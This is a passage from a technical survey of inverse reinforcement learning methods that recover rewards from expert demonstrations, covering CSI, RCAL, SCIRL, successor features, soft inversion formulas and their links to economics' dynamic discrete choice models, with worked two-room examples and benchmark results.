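Klein tested the heuristic version of CSI, which uses only the expert's transitions, on two standard problems. Klein compared it with SCIRL, the same group's structured-classification algorithm, and with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a trajectory-matching method that also needs transitions from random behaviour.

In the mountain car problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a slope too steep to climb from a standstill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The expert's trajectories all began far from the goal with the car at rest or rolling away from it, and they never covered states near the goal in which the car was moving away from it. Klein gave the algorithms 10, 30, 100 or 300 expert samples, and the two smaller sets typically held less than one complete trajectory. The test started the car anywhere in the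 state space and counted the steps it took to reach the goal, up to 300. CSI used a support vector machine as its classifier and the corresponding regressor with default settings.

In the highway simulator, the agent drives a car that is faster than the other traffic. The road has three lanes and a verge on each side. The car has three speeds, and at each step the agent can move left or right, speed up, slow down or change nothing. It sees one other car at a time, and when it overtakes that car, another appears in a random lane. At top speed it cannot avoid a car in its own lane. The 729 states and five actions give 3,645 state-action pairs. The expert's reward is 1 for top speed, −1 for a collision and −0.5 for leaving the road. A driver can avoid both collisions and the verge by going slowly, or go fast without collisions by using the verge, so the observer has to work out which trade-off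 the expert is making. Klein used between 9 and 400 expert samples and measured the average value of the resulting policy over all states.

On the mountain car, CSI and SCIRL both did better than relative entropy, and with more than 10 samples both came close to the expert. On the highway, the three methods performed similarly, with CSI doing best. Klein had found in the same set-ups that the classifier alone did worse than SCIRL and relative entropy. The table gives the p-values for the difference between CSI and SCIRL over 100 repetitions. Klein took values below 0.01 to show a real difference.

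| Mountain car: expert samples | p-value | Highway: expert samples | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 49 | 0.0089 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 100 | 0.0018 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

CSI was better with 10 samples on the mountain car and with 49 or more on the highway. The p-values are tiny, so chance does not explain the difference, but they don't measure its size, and Klein describes CSI's overall advantage as slight.

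The comparison with the classifier is uneven because a recovered reward still has to be turned into a policy. In the highway task, Klein did this by dynamic programming with the true transition probabilities, which the classifier did not have. In the mountain car task, the planning step used 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each, far more data than the expert supplied.

### A penalty on the implied reward

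CSI's classifier takes no account of the dynamics, which enter only after its training is over. Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning (RCAL), which Piot and colleagues proposed in 2014, brings them into the training itself. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_E}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}\left[\max_a\{q(s_i,a)+\ell(s_i,a)\}-q(s_i,\pi_E(s_i))\right]+\frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\left|q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_{a}q(s'_j,a)\right|.$$

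The first sum is a large-margin classification loss over $N_E$ expert examples. The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action, so the loss reaches zero when the expert's action has a $q$ value at least 1 higher than any other action's. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda$, is the average size of the reward that $q$ implies over $N_P$ transitions. RCAL returns the greedy policy of $q$, so there is no forward problem left to solve. If the reward is needed, applying the inverse Bellman operator to $q$ gives it.

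Piot and colleagues give two reasons for preferring rewards that are zero almost everywhere. First, many score functions can fit a small number of demonstrations, and any sensible restriction makes the result depend less on which demonstrations the learner received. Second, in their earlier experiments, plain classification did well when the expert's reward was informative at every step, whereas inverse reinforcement learning did better when the reward was sparse. They therefore assume that the problems in which dynamics matter are the ones with sparse rewards.

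The penalty affects which of the shaped rewards the method selects. Suppose the expert's data contains each of the two rooms once and the transition data contains each of the four state-action pairs once. The three rewards below explain the expert equally well and differ only by shaping. The warmth reward is doubled here because its Q-values would otherwise differ by only 0.5 within a room, less than the margin.

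| Reward | s0, move | s0, stay | s1, stay | s1, move | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, doubled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| From scores of 1 and 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of RCAL's objective, λ = 0.1 | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

RCAL's objective favours a positive reward for staying in the warm room and an equally large negative reward for staying in the cold one. The warmth reward has just as many zeros but scores worst on this objective, because the penalty depends on the size of the rewards. If the expert was seeking warmth, this preference for small rewards leads away from the true reward.

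The penalty is more useful in states that the expert never visited. Suppose the expert's data doesn't include a third room, where "move" leads to the warm room and "stay" does nothing, and the top score in the warm room is 1. A classifier with a separate score for every state and action learns nothing about the third room. RCAL's penalty there is zero if moving scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and staying scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent moves to the warm room, which the expert's data covers.

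When transitions are random, the penalty is biased. A single transition gives an unbiased estimate of the implied reward, but the absolute value of that estimate is too large on average. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and an action with a score of 0.75 leads half the time to a state with a top score of 1 and half the time to one with a top score of 2. The estimates are 0.25 and −0.25, and the implied reward is their average, 0, but the penalty counts 0.25 each time. Piot and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that, with enough data, the penalty is never smaller than the true average size of the implied reward, so a small penalty implies a small reward. The converse fails because noise in the environment can give a good score function a large penalty. Their 2016 follow-up, *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, calls this kind of bias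 uncontrolled. It confines its experiments to deterministic environments, where the bias disappears, and suggests averaging over similar transitions in random ones.

### Boosting and local minima

RCAL minimises its objective by boosting, which builds a function as a weighted sum of simple ones, each fitted to correct the sum so far. The simple functions are classification trees that take a state and an action and output 1 or −1, so the user does not have to design features.

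The scores start at zero, and each round turns the gradient of the objective into labels for a new tree. In each expert example, the expert's action gets the label −1, and the action with the highest score after adding the margin gets +1. In each transition, the action taken gets the sign of its implied reward as its label, and the top action at the next state gets the opposite sign. These two labels have weights of $\lambda N_E/N_P$ and $\gamma\lambda N_E/N_P$ respectively, while labels from expert examples have a weight of 1. The algorithm then multiplies the tree by a step size, which falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and subtracts the result from $q$. In the two rooms, the first round gives the expert's actions a score of 1 and the others −1. These scores satisfy both margins, so the labels from the expert examples cancel and the next round serves only to shrink the implied rewards.

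The penalty makes the objective non-convex, so boosting may stop at a local minimum, and Piot and colleagues do not guarantee that it will find the global one. In a follow-up paper, they rewrite the objective as the difference of two convex functions, using the identity $|f-g|=2\max(f,g)-(f+g)$. An algorithm can then replace the subtracted function with its tangent at the current point, minimise the resulting convex function, and repeat. The objective never rises, and the algorithm reaches a local minimum in finite time if its iterates stay bounded. In random deterministic environments, this method performed only slightly better than gradient descent.

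### RCAL's experiments

Piot and colleagues tested RCAL with 30 trees and $\lambda=0.1$ on the highway simulator, using five expert trajectories of varying length. They measured the fraction of the expert's value that each learned policy lost, averaged over 100 data sets. For SCIRL and relative entropy, they had to compute policies from the learned rewards. They used least-squares policy iteration, which learns from recorded transitions, so every method used the same data.

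With only the expert's transitions, least-squares policy iteration failed to converge, and the rewards from SCIRL and relative entropy were of little use. RCAL did better than the same boosted classifier without the penalty, and its lead became large when the researchers added 100 random trajectories of 10 steps. With these added, RCAL and SCIRL reached about the same performance, though RCAL did so with shorter expert trajectories. RCAL used 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features.

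The second test used 100 randomly generated environments with up to 100,000 states. Each action led to between 2 and 10 possible next states that lay close together, as in a noisy physical system. The reward was 1 in a tenth of the states and 0 elsewhere. RCAL did best, slightly outperforming the boosted classifier when it had only expert transitions and clearly outperforming it when it also had random ones. Since these environments are stochastic, the bias in the penalty evidently did not cancel its benefit. But their rewards are sparse by construction, as RCAL assumes, and the highway reward is fairly sparse too. Both tests also judged RCAL by its policy, so they don't show how closely its implied reward resembles the true one.

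### Choosing the offset between states

Later score-first methods handle more explicitly the number that a classifier can add to all the scores in a state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets this number by normalisation. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate it in a separate step, in tasks with continuous actions such as controlling a robot hand. Both methods are for soft experts.

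Their method first trains a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions through small corrections. For a soft expert, the corrections show how the soft Q-value changes with the action, so a network can learn the soft Q-function up to an unknown offset $b(s)$ in each state. A second network learns offsets that make the squared implied rewards small along recorded transitions and bring the value of terminal states to zero. The last stage is a regression on the implied rewards, as in CSI. Like RCAL's penalty, this offset rule is mostly a preference for small rewards, although the terminal states add some real information.

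Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others on six maze and manipulation tasks. Counting the time to train the diffusion policy, it took 41 to 69 per cent less time than the fastest other method on each task. Its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. Removing the offsets made the results worse on every task they tried. So did using only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns only from actions close to the expert's.

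## Fitting a classifier whose weights are the reward

CSI trains a classifier that ignores the dynamics, then accounts for them with a regression. Structured classification for inverse reinforcement learning (SCIRL), which Klein and colleagues published in 2012, a year before CSI, instead puts the dynamics into the classifier's inputs. The weights the classifier learns are then the weights of a reward, so SCIRL doesn't have to compute the reward from the classifier's scores.

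### Scores that are linear in the reward

SCIRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R_\theta(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$. The expert's Q-function under such a reward is the expected discounted sum of $\theta^\top\phi$ over the states it passes through. Since the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

$$Q^{\pi_E}_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\mu(s,a),\qquad \mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\text{then }\pi_E\right].$$

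Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the expert's feature expectation from a start that fixes the first action as well as the state. It depends on the dynamics and on the expert's policy but not on the reward, so an observer can estimate it without knowing $\theta$. SCIRL has three steps:

1. Estimate $\mu(s,a)$ for each state in the expert's data and every action.
2. Train a linear classifier on the expert's state-action pairs, using $\theta^\top\hat\mu(s,a)$ as the score.
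3. Return the reward $R_\theta(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$.

If the expert's action has the highest score in every state and the expectations are exact, the expert cannot gain under $R_\theta$ by deviating once, so its policy is optimal. Any classifier with a linear score will do. Klein and colleagues used a large-margin one, which minimises

$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\max_a\{\theta^\top\hat\mu(s_i,a)+\ell(s_i,a)\}-\theta^\top\hat\mu(s_i,a_i)\right]+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

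where $\ell$ is the same margin as in RCAL.

In the two-room example, with one feature for each room, the expectations are discounted numbers of steps.

| State | Action | Steps in s0 | Steps in s1 | Score with weights −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | move (expert) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s0 | stay | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| s1 | stay (expert) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| s1 | move | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In either room, the expert's action leads to half a discounted step less in the cold and half a discounted step more in the warm. A margin of 1 therefore requires the weight for s1 to exceed the weight for s0 by at least 2, and the smallest weights that do so are −1 for s0 and +1 for s1. These weights are the warmth reward doubled and then lowered by 1, and they would also guide an agent correctly in the rewired rooms.

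That success comes from the choice of features, since a reward on rooms alone cannot penalize a particular action. With four features instead, one for each state-action pair, the smallest weights that achieve the margin are 0.2 for moving and −0.6 for staying in the cold room, and −0.2 for moving and 0.6 for staying in the warm room. The expert is still optimal, but in the rewired rooms an agent with this reward goes to the cold room and stays there.

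### Estimating the expectations

Each component of $\mu$ is the expert's Q-function for a reward equal to one feature. Any method for evaluating a fixed policy can therefore estimate it. If the transition probabilities are known, the exact answer is

$$\mu_a=\Phi+\gamma P_a(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}\Phi,$$

where $\Phi$ has one row of features per state, and $P_a$ and $P_E$ are the transition matrices for action $a$ and for the expert's policy. The matrix inverse is the expensive part, but all features and actions share it, so the cost is of the same order as evaluating one policy. In the two rooms, the inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), which are the expectations for the expert's own actions.

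Without the probabilities, an observer can use temporal-difference learning, which exploits the relation between successive steps: on average, $\mu(s,a)$ equals $\phi(s)+\gamma\mu(s',\pi_E(s'))$. Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced a method of this kind, LSTD-µ, in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011). It approximates each component of $\mu$ by a linear function of a second set of features, $\psi(s,a)$, and finds all the coefficients $\Xi$ at once from recorded transitions:

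$$\Xi=\left(\Psi^\top(\Psi-\gamma\Psi')\right)^{-1}\Psi^\top\tilde\Phi.$$

The $i$-th rows of $\Psi$, $\Psi'$ and $\tilde\Phi$ are $\psi(s_i,a_i)$, $\psi(s'_i,\pi_E(s'_i))$ and $\phi(s_i)$. The recorded actions need not be the expert's, but the observer must know what the expert would do in each next state $s'_i$. One way to collect such data is to have the expert act as usual except for an occasional random action.

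Klein adapts a known error bound to LSTD-µ. With high probability, the error is at most that of the best linear fit for the worst component, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The bound depends on the number of reward features only through a logarithm. Klein also tested the estimates on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. Klein ran two versions of a trajectory-matching algorithm, one with LSTD-µ and one with near-exact expectations from a simulator. Over 100 repetitions, both versions improved in the same way as the amount of random data grew. Both also had to solve forward problems from that data, which evidently required more data than estimating the expectations.

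An observer who can run the expert's policy in a simulator can estimate the feature expectations with rollouts. Each rollout starts in a state from the expert's data, takes a chosen action, then follows the expert's policy and adds up the discounted features. Ten rollouts for each of five actions in 400 states make 20,000 rollouts. The classifier uses the expectations only at the states in the data, so the observer does not have to extrapolate to others.

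The hardest case is the one in which only the expert's own transitions are available. They can give good estimates for the expert's actions but reveal almost nothing about the alternatives. Klein and colleagues fill the gap with a heuristic:

$$\hat\mu(s,a)=\gamma\,\hat\mu(s,\pi_E(s))\qquad\text{for every }a\ne\pi_E(s).$$

This heuristic treats any action other than the expert's as a wasted step in which the agent collects no features before events continue as if the expert had acted. Klein compares it to a passenger in a driving-school car who briefly nudges the second set of controls before the driver corrects the course. Klein warns that the heuristic probably fails where a small mistake puts the agent in a situation it can hardly escape. The simplest version also estimates the feature expectations for the expert's actions from a single recorded trajectory, by adding up the discounted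 features from each step to the end. This works for nearly deterministic environments, but the estimates get worse towards the end of the recording.

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, also use only the expert's data. They estimate the feature expectations with deep networks and train a separate imitation network to supply an initial policy and a set of features. They report better results than earlier methods on control benchmarks and on sepsis treatment in intensive care.

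### The bound and its proof

SCIRL's theorem is an expert-optimality guarantee, like CSI's. Let $v^*$ and $v^E$ be the values of the optimal policy and of the expert's policy under the recovered reward $R$, and let $\rho_E$ be the expert's long-run distribution over states, as in CSI's bound. Then

$$0\le\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\left[v^*(s)-v^E(s)\right]\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_Q+\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_c\,\lVert R\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

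- $\varepsilon_c$ is the classifier's error rate, as in CSI's bound.
- $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the reward in any state.
- $\varepsilon_Q$ measures the effect of poorly estimated expectations. The score of action $a$ is off by $e(s,a)=\theta^\top(\hat\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a))$, and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the average over $\rho_E$ of the largest $e$ in a state minus the smallest. An error that is the same for all actions does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.
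- $C$ measures how far other policies can stray from the expert's states. Let $c(t)$ be the largest ratio, over all states and all sequences of $t$ policies, between the probability of being in a state after $t$ steps from $\rho_E$ and its probability under $\rho_E$. Then $C=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^tc(t)$.

**From the long run to a single step.** Let $g(s)=\max_aQ^{\pi_E}(s,a)-v^E(s)$ be what the expert could gain by deviating once in state $s$. The optimal agent's first action gains at most $g(s)$ over the expert's. After that, its remaining advantage is the same difference in values at the next state, discounted. Repeating the argument gives

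$$v^*(s)-v^E(s)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tg(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

The optimal agent may visit states in different proportions from the expert, which can multiply the average gain at step $t$ by up to $c(t)$. Summing over the steps shows that the expert's average shortfall is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $g$ over $\rho_E$.

The classifier picks the action with the highest estimated score, which is the true Q-value plus an error $e$. The best action's true Q-value can exceed that of the chosen action by at most the largest error minus the smallest, because the best action's estimated score is no higher. On average, this bound is $\varepsilon_Q$.

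The last step compares the Q-values of the classifier's action and the expert's. Where the two actions agree, the Q-values are equal. Where they disagree, the Q-values differ only through the value of the next state, because the immediate reward depends only on the current state. Values lie between $-\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ and $\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, so the Q-values differ by at most $2\gamma\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Disagreements occur at a rate of $\varepsilon_c$, so the average difference is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon_c\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Adding this to $\varepsilon_Q$ bounds the average of $g$ and completes the proof.

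If the discount factor is 0.9, the classifier errs 5 per cent of the time, rewards lie between −1 and 1, expectations are exact and $C=1$, the bound is 10 × 0.05 × 18 = 9. Values then lie between −10 and 10, so the shortfall cannot exceed 20. If the discount factor is instead 0.99, the bound rises to 990, although the shortfall cannot exceed 200. Even with exact expectations and $C=1$, the bound is informative only for error rates below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 11 per cent for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 per cent for 0.99.

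In practice, $C$ will be greater than 1. It equals 1 only if the agent's actions cannot change how likely it is to be in any state, and then every policy would be optimal for a reward on states. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot and colleagues restate the theorem with a $C$ that covers only the optimal policy for the recovered reward. In the two rooms, the original $C$ is infinite, for the same reason that CSI's coefficient can be. The restated $C$ is 1 for the reward of −1 and +1, since an agent that seeks warmth stays there too. Piot and colleagues caution that their $C$ need not be 1 in general. Their version also allows rewards that depend on the action. The immediate rewards may then differ when the classifier and the expert disagree, which raises the bound from 9 to 10.

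Klein regards $\varepsilon_Q$ as the hardest term to control, and expects the regression error in CSI's bound to be easier to keep small.

### Testing the reply about the zero reward

Klein and colleagues answer the zero-reward objection by pointing out that a classifier with zero weights would have to choose at random. They add that the bound scales with the reward, so one could fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which excludes the zero reward.

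With exact expectations, the reply holds in the two rooms. Zero weights miss the margin in both, and a small step towards −1 and +1 reduces the loss however strongly the classifier penalises large weights. Now suppose that the expert switches rooms at every step. Klein points out that no reward on states alone can make this the only optimal policy in such an environment. Compared with staying, moving out of the cold room exchanges a third of a discounted step in the cold for a third in the warm, and moving out of the warm room does the reverse. If both rooms appear equally often in the data, any weights that improve the score in one room worsen it by as much in the other. The penalty on large weights then makes zero the best choice, so SCIRL returns the zero reward, which it was supposed to avoid.

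The classifier's error rate is one half, no better than guessing, but no other reward on the two rooms achieves a lower one. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest achievable error depends on the features, and expect well-chosen features to prevent the problem. The observer can at least tell from the high error rate that something is wrong.

The heuristic for expert-only data can fail undetected. For the original expert, with correct expectations for its own actions, the heuristic assigns (0.5, 0.5) to staying in the cold room and (0, 1) to leaving the warm one. The smallest weights that achieve the margin are now +1 for both rooms. With these weights, the expert's action scores 2 and the other action scores 1 in each room, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But the recovered reward is constant, so every policy is optimal for it. Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't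 exclude this reward. Only $\varepsilon_Q$, which equals 1 here, reveals the problem, and the observer cannot compute it without the missing transitions.

A short recording can hide the failure. If the expert's data is a single three-step trajectory through the cold, warm and warm rooms, the simplest version of the heuristic gives weights of 0.5 for the cold room and 2 for the warm room. This reward favours warmth only because of where the recording stops. At the last step, the estimated count for the warm room is 1 instead of the true value of 2, so the classifier has to raise that room's weight to achieve the margin.

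### The highway experiment

Klein and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results with the simplest version of the heuristic on the highway simulator. They used 729 features, one for each combination of the car's 9 horizontal positions and 3 speeds with the 3 horizontal and 9 vertical positions of the nearest other car. In an earlier version of the task, by contrast, the features were so informative that random positive weights produced acceptable driving. They gave SCIRL between 9 expert transitions (3 trajectories of 3 steps) and 400 (20 trajectories of 20 steps), with each trajectory starting in a random state. The discount factor was 0.9, and they repeated each experiment 50 times.

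They compared SCIRL both with a plain classifier trained on the same data and with the projection algorithm, a trajectory-matching method. The projection algorithm ran for 70 iterations and had the full model of the environment, from which it computed every expectation and optimal policy exactly. They scored each method by the value of its policy under the expert's true reward, averaged over all states.

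With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched the projection algorithm, and both performed almost as well as the expert. The plain classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was roughly a hundred times faster than the 70 iterations of the projection algorithm, though Klein and colleagues do not give exact times.

The theorem does not explain this success, because it doesn't cover the heuristic and bounds a different quantity. The heuristic's form suggests a simpler explanation. With one feature per state, the weights that minimise $J$ are a sum of the expert's estimated expectations with non-negative coefficients. The reward is therefore never negative, and is positive only in states that the expert visited. An agent that plans with this reward heads for the states where the expert spent its time, which is a sensible way to drive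 if the expert soon reaches good positions and holds them. But the reward contains no penalty for a collision, since a crash that the expert never had is worth 0, like any other unvisited state.

On the mountain car, SCIRL did better with 30 expert samples than Klein's plain classifier or relative entropy did with 300. At a summer workshop in 2012, Klein and others used SCIRL to learn a reward for controlling a robot arm through a brain-computer interface. They ran out of time to collect the data needed to optimise the reward, so they could not tell how good it was.

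### Learning the features as well

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls SCIRL's feature expectations *successor features*. Once an agent knows them for a policy, it can compute that policy's value under new reward weights with a single weighted sum. The paper notes that a linear reward is not restrictive in principle, since one of the features could be the reward itself, though this is little help to an observer trying to recover the reward. The factorisation is still used, for example in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024).

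Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, learn the features from demonstrations by several agents with different goals, such as the drivers around a self-driving car. Their method, inverse temporal difference learning, treats each demonstrator as a soft expert with its own successor features $\Psi^k$ and weights $w^k$. It alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Fit $\Psi^k$ and $w^k$ so that choosing actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\Psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k)$ reproduces the demonstrator's choices.
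2. Fit reward features $\Phi$, shared by all the demonstrators, so that $\Psi^k(s,a)$ is close to $\Phi(s,a)+\gamma\Psi^k(s',a')$ along the recorded trajectories, adjusting $\Psi^k$ as well.

The reward of demonstrator $k$ is then $\Phi(s,a)^\top w^k$. SCIRL starts with reward features and works out their expectations and then the weights, whereas this method fits the expectations and weights to the behaviour and derives the reward features from them. With a single demonstrator and a weight fixed at 1, $\Psi$ is a Q-function and $\Phi$ is the reward it implies, so the method is a score-first method for soft experts. Filos and colleagues prove that the features it finds explain the demonstrations, but only up to reward shaping. Learned features of states and actions can represent fines as easily as warmth, so they lack the restriction that allowed SCIRL to recover the right reward in the two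 rooms.

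## Starting from the expert's action probabilities

An optimal expert's choices show which action is best in each state, and a soft expert's choices also show how much better it is, because a soft expert takes better actions more often. Suppose from here on that the expert in the two rooms takes its preferred action 80 per cent of the time, moving out of the cold room and staying in the warm one, and that the weight $\sigma$ of its entropy bonus is 1. The gap between the two soft Q-values in each room is then log 4, or about 1.39, because the expert chooses the two actions in a ratio of 4 to 1. A score-first method can use these frequencies directly, and one can write down exactly which reward functions are consistent with them.

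### The soft inversion formula

Let $V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$ be the soft value of a state. A soft expert chooses each action with probability $e^{Q(s,a)}/e^{V(s)}$, so $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The soft Bellman equation makes $Q(s,a)$ equal to the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

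For other values of $\sigma$, the first term becomes $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

The observer can estimate $\log\pi$ from the expert's behaviour, but the behaviour does not constrain $V$. If the observer chooses any function $V$ of the state and computes $r$ from the formula, then $\log\pi+V$ solves the soft Bellman equation for $r$, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1 and so $\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)}=V(s)$. The expert's policy is therefore the soft-optimal policy for $r$, whichever $V$ the observer chose. In the two-room example, a reward consists of four numbers, but the policy has only two free frequencies, one per room. The two missing numbers are the values of $V$ in s0 and s1, and changing them shapes the reward.

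The simplest choice is $V=0$, which makes the reward $\log\pi$. In the two rooms, this reward is −0.22 for the preferred actions and −1.61 for the others. Every state then has a soft value of 0, so a soft agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. It chooses actions with the expert's probabilities whatever the transition probabilities are, so using this reward is equivalent to copying the expert's policy.

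A normalisation gives a different $V$. Suppose the observer believes that "stay" earns 0 in both rooms. In the cold room the formula becomes $0=-1.61+V(s_0)-0.5\,V(s_0)$, so $V(s_0)=3.22$. The same calculation for the warm room gives $V(s_1)=0.45$. "Move" then earns −0.22 + 3.22 − 0.22 = 2.77 in the cold room and −1.61 + 0.45 − 1.61 = −2.77 in the warm room.

The table compares this with other normalisations. Its last column gives the probability that a soft agent with the reward picks the action that leads to the warm room in the rewired rooms. This probability is the same from either room.

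| Normalisation | s0, move | s0, stay | s1, stay | s1, move | Picks warmth after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V is 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 20% |
| "Stay" earns 0 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | −2.77 | 2% |
| "Move" earns 0 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 39% |
| The two actions average 0 in each room | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 20% |
| Reward depends only on the room, and is 0 in s0 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 80% |

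All five rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert really wants warmth, the worst assumption is that "stay" earns nothing. With the resulting reward, an agent collects 2.77 for every "move" in the cold room, and after the rewiring it can keep collecting this forever without leaving the room.

The choice of normalisation matters much less as long as the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward that fits assigns the same difference in value to any two policies. In all five rows, an agent starting in the cold room gets 2.77 more value by always taking the preferred action than by always staying. The normalisation matters when the dynamics or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

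The action frequencies also don't determine the scale of the reward. A reward of 1 for a warm room leads an expert with $\sigma=0.36$ to the same behaviour as a reward of 2.77 leads an expert with $\sigma=1$. The formula gives a reward for any policy that assigns every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the expert was soft.

### The same model in economics

Economists derived this formula first, from a different explanation of why people's choices vary. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent receives $r(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$ for taking action $a$. The shock $\varepsilon_a$ stands for every influence on the agent that the observer cannot see, such as a mood or a special offer. Each action gets a new, independent shock at every step. The agent sees the shocks before it chooses and always takes the action that is best given those shocks.

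Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this agent and the soft expert are the same model when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. The proof compares what happens in a single state:

- **With shocks.** The agent picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$. For Gumbel shocks with unit scale, action $a$ wins with probability $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$. If the shocks average 0, the expected value of the winner is $\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$.
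- **With an entropy bonus.** The agent picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives the same probabilities, and the maximum is again $\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$.

The two agents have the same choice rule and the same formula for the value of a state, so they have the same Bellman equations, which have only one solution. Both agents therefore produce the same distribution of trajectories, and we could not tell them apart from any record of states and actions. In the two-room example, we can say either that the expert randomises or that temporary shocks overturn a lead of 1.39 on one visit in five. Shocks with a nonzero mean only add a constant to all the Q-values.

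Economics also had both of the strategies that this report describes. John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines used reward search. An outer loop adjusted the parameters of the reward to make the manager's decisions as likely as possible, and an inner loop solved the forward problem for each setting. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way around the inner loop. They started from the observed frequencies and used the fact that differences between log-probabilities are differences between Q-values:

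$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

This is a score-first method that predates CSI by twenty years. Its drawback is that the observer must estimate the transition probabilities and simulate from them. Kang points out that such estimates get exponentially harder as the number of variables in a state grows, and Rust's inner loop has the same problem with computing time.

Economists usually deal with the free function $V$ by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with proving that these rewards, together with the action frequencies, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, determine all the others. In Rust's bus problem, the action with the known reward is replacing the engine.

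According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025), economists need one exact reward so that they can simulate a change, such as sending a customer a coupon, and they make a strong assumption to get it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have more often settled for a set of rewards compatible with the data.

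### One action with a known reward

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) brought the economists' assumption into inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks. PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward, which the method estimates in that order. The observer must know the reward $g(s)$ of one *anchor action* $a_A$ in every state. This action is usually doing nothing. For example, a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing there. The paper illustrates the method with airlines' decisions to enter markets.

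1. **Policy.** Estimate the expert's action probabilities $\hat\pi$. Any method that produces probabilities will do. Geng and colleagues use adversarial training, in which one network imitates the expert while another learns to tell the two apart.
2. **Q-function of the anchor.** Solve the following equation for $Q_A(s)$, the soft Q-value of the anchor action:
$$Q_A(s)=g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_A(s')-\log\hat\pi(a_A\mid s')\;\middle|\;s,a_A\right].$$
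3. **Q-function of the other actions.** Add the differences in log-probability, as Hotz and Miller did: $\hat Q(s,a)=Q_A(s)+\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\log\hat\pi(a_A\mid s)$.
4. **Reward.** Train a regressor $h(s,a)$ to predict $Q_A(s')-\log\hat\pi(a_A\mid s')$ from the current state and action, and return $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\gamma h(s,a)$.

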